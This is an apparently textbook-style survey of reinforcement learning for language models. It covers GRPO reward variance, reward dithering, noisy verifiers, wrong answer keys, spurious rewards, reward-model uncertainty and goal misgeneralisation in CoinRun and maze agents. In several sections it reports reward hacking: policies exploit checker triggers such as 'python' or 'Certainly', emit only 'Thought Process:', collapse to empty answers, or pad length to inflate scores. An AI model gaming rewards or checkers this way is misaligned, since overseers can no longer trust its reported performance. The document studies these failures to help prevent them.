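Low variance causes a second problem when rewards are pass-or-fail. GRPO estimates the gradient from a small group of answers, and when success is rare, most groups contain no correct answers. If each answer is right with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is all right or all wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

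| Success rate | Reward variance | Uniform groups of 8 | Uniform groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | 85% | 27% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | almost none |
| 90% | 0.09 | 43% | 0.1% |

In a larger group, the answers are less likely to all get the same reward, but the expected gradient doesn't increase. At a success rate of 2%, the gradient stays small however many answers the model writes.

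One practical response is to drop the uniform groups, as DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does. It samples more prompts to replace them, so every update uses a full batch of informative groups. *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a different remedy, notes that DAPO's filtering makes better use of samples but slows training. At a 2% success rate, for example, it takes an average of 6.7 groups of eight, or about 54 attempts, to get one group with any signal. Filtering also mostly discards the hardest and easiest prompts. A single group of eight failures is weak evidence that a prompt is too hard, since a prompt with a 30% success rate produces such a group about 6% of the time.

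Trainers can avoid some of this waste by choosing prompts of middling difficulty in advance. The choice need not be precise, because any success rate between 20% and 80% gives at least 64% of the maximum variance. It does need updating during training, because middling prompts may become easy as the model improves. Selecting prompts by variance also seems to help outside reinforcement learning. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model directly on pairs of answers that people had compared. Using only the 10% of prompts with the most varied preferences gave a better final model than using all of them. The model trained on all the prompts peaked after about 64% of the data, and training on the smaller set gave a better result than that peak with less than a sixth as many examples.

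Both kinds of selection favour what the model can already do some of the time. A prompt with a success rate near zero needs another method, such as the short supervised finetuning that Razin and colleagues used. Raising its success rate from 2% to 10% would cut the share of groups of eight answers that all score the same from 85% to 43%.

Researchers also disagree about dividing by the group's standard deviation, which gives more weight to hard prompts with rare successes. For the one-parameter policy and large groups, the influence of a prompt with success rate $p$ is $p(1-p)$ without the division and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it. The division therefore raises the influence of a prompt with a 2% success rate from 8% to 28% of that of a prompt with a 50% success rate.

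The argument against the division is that it changes the goal of training. The policy maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of its success rate $p$, and this quantity rises about three times as much when $p$ goes from 1% to 5% as when it goes from 48% to 52%. Prompts that the model nearly always gets right get the same extra weight, although the model has little left to learn from them. And if the one reward that differs from the others in a group is a grading error, the division magnifies the error.

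When a learned reward model scores eight answers between 0.500 and 0.502, the differences may be meaningless. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns of this problem when discussing a simpler fix than dividing by the standard deviation, which is to multiply all rewards by a constant. When the true gradient is tiny, noise may dominate the estimate, and scaling up the rewards also scales up the noise. In preliminary experiments, the multiplication did not change the results. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore restore a real difference that the reward model has compressed, but it can't create one.

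### Adding random noise to the rewards

Wei and colleagues propose breaking the ties at random. Their method, ReDit (short for reward dithering), adds a separate small random number, zero on average, to each answer's reward before GRPO computes the advantages. In the main experiments, these numbers were drawn either uniformly from −0.05 to 0.05 or from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, about 0.029.

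According to the paper, ReDit matches ordinary GRPO in about 10% of the training steps and does 4% better when both train for equally long. The first claim is based on runs in which 1,000 steps with noise did at least as well as 9,000 steps without it. Of the three datasets, the 4% figure fits only MATH, a set of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 48.0% to 52.6%. Accuracy rose less on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems (89.1% to 90.8%), and on the geometry problems of Geometry3K (43.1% to 44.7%).

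The results tables list one accuracy for each setting and don't show how much it varies between random seeds. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so an accuracy near 90% has a sampling error of about 0.8 percentage points, and a single gain of 1.7 points could be partly luck. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, because the noise also helped with three other training methods and with four models from the Llama and Mistral families. Wei and colleagues used Qwen models for their main results, and earlier work had found that even random rewards can improve those models, so testing other families was a sensible precaution.

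It isn't obvious why noise that carries no information about quality should help. Wei and colleagues prove that the noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged but makes the gradient estimates more variable. They argue that this variability keeps the policy moving where the gradient is nearly zero. For their third result, they add the variance of the noise to the reward variance in the minimum-time theorem and conclude that training can go faster.

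That last step doesn't work. The theorem is about a policy that follows its exact expected gradient. The paper's own first result shows that the noise doesn't change this gradient, so such a policy would take exactly as long to train as before. The reward variance in the theorem comes from differences between answers, whereas the noise is drawn afresh every time and doesn't favour any answer. Lowering the minimum training time also doesn't show that training gets faster. The paper's upper limit on the training time has a similar weakness, because it comes from a theorem about a specially constructed reward model that scores one good answer far above the rest.

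The noise does have a large effect on uniform groups, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. When eight answers all fail, the noise is the only difference between them, and the division scales it up to advantages of around +1 and −1, as large as those in an evenly split group. The model then gets a full-sized update in a random direction instead of none. In a group with one right answer, the noise changes the advantages by only about 0.09. A random update is as likely to hurt as to help, but some may make a correct answer more likely, and real differences in reward can then guide training.

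When Wei and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail rewards with continuous scores from a reward model, the noise made no visible difference. This fits the explanation, because such scores rarely tie exactly. But they also found that noise of up to 0.01 helped much less than noise of up to 0.05, which fits badly, because the division should make the two almost equivalent in a uniform group. Noise of up to 0.5 could lower performance, as expected once noise starts to obscure the real rewards.

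An independent replication could test the explanation by adding noise only to uniform groups in some runs and only to mixed groups in others, with several seeds for each. Wei and colleagues report that ReDit clearly beat DAPO's filtering, which drops uniform groups. If ReDit's benefit came from those groups, this result would mean that random updates from them are better than none.

### Learning the reward model's mistakes quickly

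High reward variance lets a policy quickly learn to give the answers that the reward model scores highest. If the spread-out model in the table above instead gave 1.0 to answer C, 0.2 to B and 0.0 to A, its variance would be the same, and the policy would quickly learn to give C, the worst answer.

A milder version of this appears in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, which trained several language models with four public reward models. Of these, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every language model and produced the largest increase in the reward used for training. But it was inaccurate, and the increase came without a matching rise in true quality. In the Pythia experiments, too, the learned reward models led early, but with longer training, true quality levelled off sooner than under the true reward and sometimes fell.

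Testing a reward model only on its choices among finished answers can miss this problem. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well at best-of-N selection, but reinforcement learning with two of them soon led to reward hacking that lowered the quality of the answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that scores on a standard accuracy benchmark did not always predict how well training went. With the smallest model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers.

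## Verifiers and reward models that make mistakes

Pass-or-fail checks make mistakes too. Rad and colleagues ask whether random errors in them only slow training down or can also change where it ends up. The answer turns on the sign of Youden's index, which can be written as

$$J = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}$$

Here $\delta_{FN}$ is the share of right answers that fail (false negatives) and $\delta_{FP}$ is the share of wrong answers that pass (false positives). This $J$ is unrelated to the expected return, which is also written $J$. A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1. A verifier that passes right and wrong answers equally often has a $J$ of 0, and one that passes wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative $J$.

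*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, collects error rates for real verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones, for a $J$ of about 0.90. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones, for a $J$ of about 0.50. Rule-based checkers mostly make mistakes over format, such as rejecting "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Language models are more likely to accept something that only looks like a solution.

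### An equation for the share of wrong answers

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly, and let a single parameter $z$ control it, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The average reward is then

$$q = (1-\delta_{FN}) - Jp$$

because right answers pass at the rate $1-\delta_{FN}$ and wrong ones pass less often by $J$. Each reward is 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by $\sigma$, so on average a right answer's advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by $J/\sigma$.

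The policy gradient pushes $z$ down by $p(1-p)$ times that gap, and a small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. Together these steps give Rad and colleagues' equation, in which $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is training time:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether the share of wrong answers rises or falls. When $J$ is positive, the share falls towards zero and the policy learns. When $J$ is negative, the share rises towards one and the policy loses the ability it started with. When $J$ is zero, the equation predicts no change. In real runs the share would still drift randomly at $J=0$, because each update uses a small group of answers instead of the true average, but it would have no tendency to improve.

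Rad and colleagues therefore conclude that, for any positive $J$, training reaches the same end point as it would with a perfect verifier, and the verifier's errors affect only how fast it gets there.

### How much slower a noisy verifier is

Suppose a verifier passes 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so $J=0.7$. Solving the equation for a policy that starts with half its answers wrong gives the following times, in units where $\eta=1$:

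| Wrong answers fall from 50% to | Perfect verifier | Verifier with J = 0.7 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 20 | 65 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 63 | 584 | 9 |

With the perfect verifier, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as $4/(\eta t)^2$, but with the noisy one it falls only as $0.57/(\eta t)$, because of the false negatives. Once nearly every answer is right, a perfect verifier gives almost all the answers in a group the same reward. GRPO then divides by a tiny standard deviation, which gives the rare wrong answer a large negative advantage. If the verifier rejects a fifth of the right answers, the standard deviation never drops below about 0.4, and a wrong answer gets the same advantage as the right answers rejected in its group.

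False positives don't have this effect. A verifier that passed 30% of wrong answers and rejected no right ones would also have a $J$ of 0.7, but errors would still fall as $1/t^2$. At the same point late in training, they would be only about 1.4 times as common as with a perfect verifier. So Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb, that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed, holds only while the policy is still wrong about half the time.

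The shared end point also depends on training without a penalty for drifting from the reference model. With the penalty, the policy settles where the push from the reward balances the pull toward the reference model. A noisier verifier weakens the push, so the policy settles at a higher share of wrong answers, however long training lasts.

### The test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. They checked its Python programs with unit tests, then randomly flipped results at chosen rates. Training ran for 1,410 steps, or two passes through 10,239 problems, with groups of eight and no drift penalty. They repeated each setting five times and measured first-attempt accuracy on 594 other problems. The untrained model scored about 12.8%.

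| J | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change fits the theory well. The claim about a shared end point remains untested, because accuracy in the runs with positive $J$ was still rising when training stopped.

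At a $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to the late decline of errors, but that part of the theory favours the verifier without false negatives, which did worse here. Their equation explains the result better when applied to the start of training. With 87% of answers wrong, $\sigma$ is about 0.19 for the verifier with only false negatives and 0.44 for the one with only false positives, so learning should be more than twice as fast with the first. When right answers are rare, a verifier that passes most wrong answers gives most of its rewards to them, while one whose only mistakes are false negatives rewards just the right ones.

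The collapse at $J=-0.1$ was much faster than the equation predicts. Its initial drift should have been about an eighth as strong as that of the run that reached 16.0%. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and scored as zero. This would add false negatives and lower $J$ further.

Other experiments mostly find that models tolerate random errors. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where $J$ is still 0.4. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the clean run when errors affected whole groups, up to 15% of them. Flipping 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

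### Wrong answers that reliably pass

The theory assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right and pass 80% of the time, 45% are ordinary wrong answers that pass 5% of the time, and the remaining 5% are wrong answers that use a trick and always pass. Overall, 14.5% of wrong answers pass, so $J$ is 0.655, which looks safe.

Training first removes most of the ordinary wrong answers. The trick then accounts for nearly all the wrong answers that remain, so the false-positive rate approaches 100% and $J$ falls towards −0.2, even though the verifier hasn't changed. Because the trick receives an average reward of 1 and a right answer receives 0.8, training shifts the policy towards the trick, as long as the policy still produces it occasionally. Measuring $J$ on the policy's early answers would not have revealed this danger.

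*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately introduced flaws into a checker for arithmetic tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, a checker that passed any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. With one that passed answers opening with "Certainly", accuracy plateaued at 64.3%. The damage depended on how much reward answers with the trigger word earned compared with other answers, and on how often the model used that word before training.

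When the "python" trigger worked only 80% of the time, training took much longer but no longer collapsed completely. When it worked 50% of the time, the model didn't exploit it, and training was nearly normal, plausibly because honest attempts yield more reward than the trigger once they succeed more than half the time.

Two errors can also interact. In one setting, the checker rejected English answers and accepted "Certainly". The Qwen model started answering in Chinese, which happened to keep it from writing "Certainly", so its training was only delayed. The OLMo model collapsed completely in the same setting.

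Models also learn to exploit flaws that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to accept answers opening with phrases typical of reasoning. After they trained a policy against this judge, 94% of its outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But leaky unit tests for a set of Python problems raised the training reward by 8 points without affecting accuracy on held-out problems, apparently because the policy couldn't learn a repeatable way to exploit the gaps in the tests.

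Using a trusted checker on some steps helps if it is done often enough. In the arithmetic tasks, when the checker was used on every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

### Correcting for known error rates

If someone knows a verifier's error rates, the rewards can be adjusted for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways of doing this. The *backward correction* replaces each reward $\tilde r$ with

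$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \delta_{FP}}{1-\delta_{FP}-\delta_{FN}}$$

If a verifier passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, $J$ is 0.7. A pass then becomes 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a fail becomes about −0.14. Right answers pass 80% of the time, so their corrected reward averages exactly 1, while wrong answers average exactly 0. The drawback is that dividing by $J$ magnifies the remaining noise when $J$ is small.

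The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate. It drops the comparison with the group's average and multiplies each answer's gradient by $\delta_{FN}$ after a pass and by $\delta_{FN}-1$ after a fail. In the example, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. They average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right answer and −0.7 for a wrong one. So on average the update only makes wrong answers less likely, and the probability they lose goes to right answers.

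Both corrections have to bypass GRPO's usual advantage calculation. The corrected reward is just the old one shifted and rescaled, so subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation would undo the shift and the rescaling.

Correcting random errors helps even though, by Rad and colleagues' analysis, the uncorrected update already points the right way when $J$ is positive. Cai and colleagues note that adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the ideal average update but does matter in practice, where groups are small and training includes clipping and a drift penalty. For example, when all eight answers in a group fail, ordinary GRPO makes no update, while the forward correction makes all eight less likely.

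In their experiments with random errors at these rates, on three small models and six mathematics benchmarks, both corrections did better than uncorrected training and nearly as well as training with clean rewards. They also tested errors that depended on format, where the verifier passed 20% of wrong answers and failed either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the format. Uncorrected training then lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format, so a positive $J$ does not guarantee progress when errors depend on how the model writes. The backward correction raised accuracy to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%.

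With a real rule-based checker, the gains were smaller. Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending some of the rejected answers to a small language model, then applied the forward correction. This beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points on average across four models. Using a language model's verdicts directly as the reward was worse than the rule-based checker for all four, and it left Llama-3.2-3B at 8.7% accuracy, down from 12.6% before training.

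One false-negative rate may not fit all questions, though. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no answer key and rejected 49% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter, so a correction based on the average rate would be wrong for both.

### Wrong answer keys

An error in an answer key affects every attempt at that question in the same way. If the key lists 12 but the correct answer is 15, the verifier rejects every correct attempt and accepts every attempt that answers 12. $J$ is then negative for that question, no matter how accurate the key is on average.

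Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier claims that such errors hardly matter. Shao and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. When Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers, 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to match equal expressions. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro and manual inspection, they removed 16.4% of the data.

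They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, whose listed answers were the model's own mistakes. It finished 8.5 to 10 points below the same model trained on correct answers, and did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When they mixed wrong and correct answers, the gap grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10% wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Several improved versions of GRPO, including the forward correction, did about as well as ordinary GRPO when half the answers were wrong. This is expected because reweighting passes and fails adds no information about what the correct answer is.

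The researchers also studied human mistakes. They took 600 examples from a widely used dataset for translating questions into database queries and found that 372 needed correcting. Five models had 5–12% lower accuracy when trained on the originals than when trained on the corrected versions.

Methods from ordinary classification offer little help. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that many of them estimate how often one class is mistaken for another, which makes sense for pictures of cats and dogs but not for mathematics answers, which have no fixed set of classes.

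The two sides of this dispute tested different kinds of error. When rewards are flipped at random, right answers still earn more on average, whereas an answer key built from the model's own mistakes reinforces the behavior that produced them. Zhu and Kang found that their model earned a 149% higher average reward on the wrong answers, so anyone reading its training log would have thought training was going very well.

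### Random rewards that raised test scores

A reward chosen by coin toss has a $J$ of 0 and should produce no systematic improvement. But Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi add that Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and that Qwen's improvement mostly disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition.

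Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't become 20% more likely, so the limit restricts only decreases in its probability. Random updates therefore make common tokens more common on average. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing out code-like steps, which works well for it, and under this explanation training made it do so more often.

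*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that this bias is too small to carry a useful signal. In its analysis, clipping under random rewards mainly changes how spread out the model's choices are. Some strong models outside the Qwen family also improve under random rewards. The paper also notes that Qwen's math models are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so part of a large gain may reflect a low starting score.

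If a model's most common answer to a question is usually right, the model can become more accurate by giving that answer more often, without learning anything new. Taking a vote among DeepSeek-R1-Zero's own answers raised its score in the same way.

Another possible explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a benchmark whose problems were not in the training data, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

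*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared versions of a model saved at different points in pre-training, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. The earliest versions barely improved with any reward, and somewhat later ones improved only with correct rewards. In mid-training, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. The paper proves that its random rewards carry no information about correctness, so any gains in those runs must have come from abilities the model already had.

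The equation only rules out learning correctness from the reward, so all of these explanations are compatible with it. Rad and colleagues' own run at $J=0$ also used a Qwen model, on programming problems, and gained 0.6 points. But when Zhu and Kang replaced each answer key with a random number, Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended well below its untrained accuracy. This is possibly because a model's answer almost never matches a random key, and when one attempt in a group of 16 does, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.9.

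How general any of this is remains uncertain, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

### Chasing an overestimated score

Learned reward models return a score instead of a pass or fail, and the score depends partly on chance in training. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave clearly different scores to one short, factual answer about who created Superman.

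A policy trained to maximise the scores of an imperfect reward model will tend to favour answers whose scores are too high. Suppose three answers have true values of 1, 1.5 and 2, and the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 2 for the first and 0.1 for the others. The worst answer then gets the highest score about 31% of the time. In a similar example by Banerjee and colleagues, a policy trained on the scores had a 39% chance of ending up worse than one that chose among the three answers at random. When the training took the uncertainty in the scores into account, that chance fell to 0.15%.

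A Q-learning agent corrects an overestimate by trying the action again, but a reward model that is no longer being trained gives an overrated answer the same inflated score every time, so the error remains.

The usual remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and subtract some multiple of the standard deviation of their scores from the average score. In the example above, subtracting one standard deviation would cut the worst answer's chance of ranking first from 31% to about 7%.

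Banerjee and colleagues leave the score alone and instead make it more costly to change the probability of an uncertain answer. Their method weights the drift penalty by the variance $\sigma^2$ of each answer's score. The best policy under this rule satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \frac{\hat R(y)-\lambda}{\beta\,\sigma^2(y)} - 1$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\hat R$ is the estimated reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\lambda$ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula printed in the paper leaves out $\lambda$. That matters, because without it, adding the same constant to every score would change the policy, and the zero point of a reward model's scores is usually arbitrary.

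The researchers trained 80 policies with this penalty and 80 without it for each of seven combinations of language model and reward source. The penalty made the variance in true reward between policies 2.5 to 9 times smaller, which made bad outcomes rarer, but it didn't change the average. In six of the seven combinations, the uncertainty was partly artificial because the researchers drew each reward at random from a range that a language model had suggested.

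The method helps only if some scores are more uncertain than others. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports a simulation in which the penalty cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.13 to 0.04 when the variances ranged from 3 to 100, but only from 0.14 to 0.12 when they ranged from 70 to 100.

Ensembles also miss any mistake that all their members share. If ten reward models learn from the same data to prefer longer answers, they will agree on a score that is too high, so the penalty for disagreement will be small. Judges can also share mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine leading language models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

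### Disagreement between different goals

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, of Apple, also penalise variance in *RVPO* (2026), but for a different reason. They consider answers that get several scores at once, for example for accuracy, safety and format. Averaging lets a high score on one make up for a failure on another. Their method puts each kind of score on a common scale within the group. In its simplest form, it then calculates an answer's advantage as

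$$A = \text{mean of the scores} - \beta \times \text{variance of the scores}$$

Suppose one answer scores 1 on all three and another scores 2.5, 2.5 and −2. Both average 1, but the second has a variance of 4.5, so with $\beta=0.2$ its advantage drops to 0.1. The main version uses a smooth approximation to the minimum score, which has a similar effect. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 0.261, compared with 0.215 for one trained with a method that averages the scores.

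The models in an ensemble all estimate the same quantity, so disagreement among them is a sign of error. In *RVPO*, the scores measure different things, so they can disagree and all be correct. The method therefore does not protect against a judge that overrates an answer on every criterion.

### Why the shape of the error matters

The variance of a reward's errors also doesn't fully measure how dangerous they are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, where extreme values are exceedingly rare, with heavy-tailed ones, where they are merely uncommon. A normally distributed error exceeds ten standard deviations less than once in $10^{23}$ answers, but a heavy-tailed error with the same variance (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) does so about once in 5,000. If a policy moves a small share $\varepsilon$ of its probability to answers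 with an error above some large value $M$, the average reward rises by about $\varepsilon M$, while the drift penalty rises by at most about $\varepsilon$ times the logarithm of how rare those answers were. With heavy tails, that logarithm grows much more slowly than $M$, so if $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{M}$, the reward grows without limit as $M$ increases while the penalty shrinks to zero. The policy gets an enormous reward but is no more useful than before. With light-tailed errors, the paper proves that relaxing the penalty leads to policies that really are better. The reward models it tested appeared to have light tails, but future sources of reward may not. A reward can also fail this badly without extreme values. In collapses that Gupta and Joshi have since collected, policies learned to give empty answers to a pass-or-fail judge, whose error can never exceed 1.

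## Mazes in which the cheese is almost always in one corner

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when every reward it receives is correct. This can happen when pursuing a simpler goal leads to the same behaviour as pursuing the intended one in all or nearly all training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new environment, the agent still acts competently but earns little reward because it pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. An agent that gets stuck against a wall in a new maze has a capability failure instead.

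### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game, to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so their number is practically unlimited.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and running to the right had always earned the same reward, and running to the right was apparently easier to learn.

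The share of coins collected can hide this failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, but a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and dropping right got it in 55.5%, so most of the coins were on the way.

Every training level ended at a wall, so the agents could also have learned to head for the wall. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the network that estimated values during training gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Two parts of one system had therefore learned different proxy goals from the same rewards.

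The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents go for the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that the coin doesn't have to move far during training. Agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level later went for coins anywhere.

A similar experiment with mazes needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large. When the region is small, a mouse that heads for the corner ends up close to the cheese, so the mistake reduces its reward only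 slightly.

### Levels that separate two goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out which training levels matter. Their definitions compare an intended goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. Returns range from 0 to 1.

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest way to the corner is also the shortest way to the cheese, so training on these levels never penalises a mouse that only aims for the corner.

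A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal gets a return on the intended goal that is more than $C$ below the best possible. Most levels with the cheese away from the corner are C-distinguishing, because a mouse can satisfy the proxy goal by going to the corner and staying there. But if walls enclose the cheese, every policy gets a return of 0 on the intended goal, so the level is non-distinguishing even though the cheese isn't in the corner.

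Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share when the agent is in use. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1. Training never finds exactly the best policy, so the researchers assume that it stops at one whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. They prove (Theorem 1) that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy that counts as near-optimal in training but, in use, pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best possible return.

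The policy constructed in the proof does whatever is best for the proxy goal in every level. This loses no return in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1, the whole return, in distinguishing levels. The policy's average loss in training is therefore at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance.

If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, ignoring it lowers the average return by at most 0.01. If training stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the best possible, it can end with a mouse that always runs to the corner. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, and ignoring it lowers the return by more than 0.9 in each level, the same mouse's average return will be more than 0.9 below the best possible.

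Theorem 1 shows that training could end with such a policy, but not how likely that is. To help with this question, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simple model in which the agent is a mixture of fixed policies and training changes only their weights. They prove that the weight of any policy with less than the highest average reward shrinks towards zero. Among policies that tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight increases its lead.

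Suppose the mixture has two policies, one that seeks the cheese and always gets 1, and one that runs to the corner and gets 1 except in distinguishing levels, where it gets 0. If their weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$, the logarithm of the ratio $w_1/w_2$ grows at the rate

$$2\,w_1 w_2\,\alpha$$

The time needed to replace the corner-running policy is therefore inversely proportional to $\alpha$, so it takes ten times as long when 1% of levels distinguish the two policies as when 10% do. If no levels distinguish them, the policies earn the same reward, so if the corner-running policy is easier to learn and starts ahead, it stays ahead.

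### Worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for a different objective. The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the difference between the best possible return there and the return that the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

*Minimax regret* means choosing the policy whose regret in its worst level is as small as possible. The average hides the difference between the two mice in this example, where 1% of training levels are distinguishing:

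| Policy | Average regret in training | Regret in its worst level | Regret if the cheese is never in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the cheese, a little clumsily everywhere | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Runs to the corner perfectly | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

By their Theorem 2, a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return when deployed, whatever the mix of levels. The policy can see which level it is in, so one policy could in principle act perfectly in all of them, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so in any mixture of levels. This argument does not depend on the share of distinguishing levels.

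The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything. Suppose two mazes look identical from the start, but the cheese is behind the left door in one and behind the right door in the other. No policy can have zero regret in both. If the worst levels contain a lot of this unavoidable regret, a policy can have the lowest possible worst-case regret and still perform worse than it could in easier levels.

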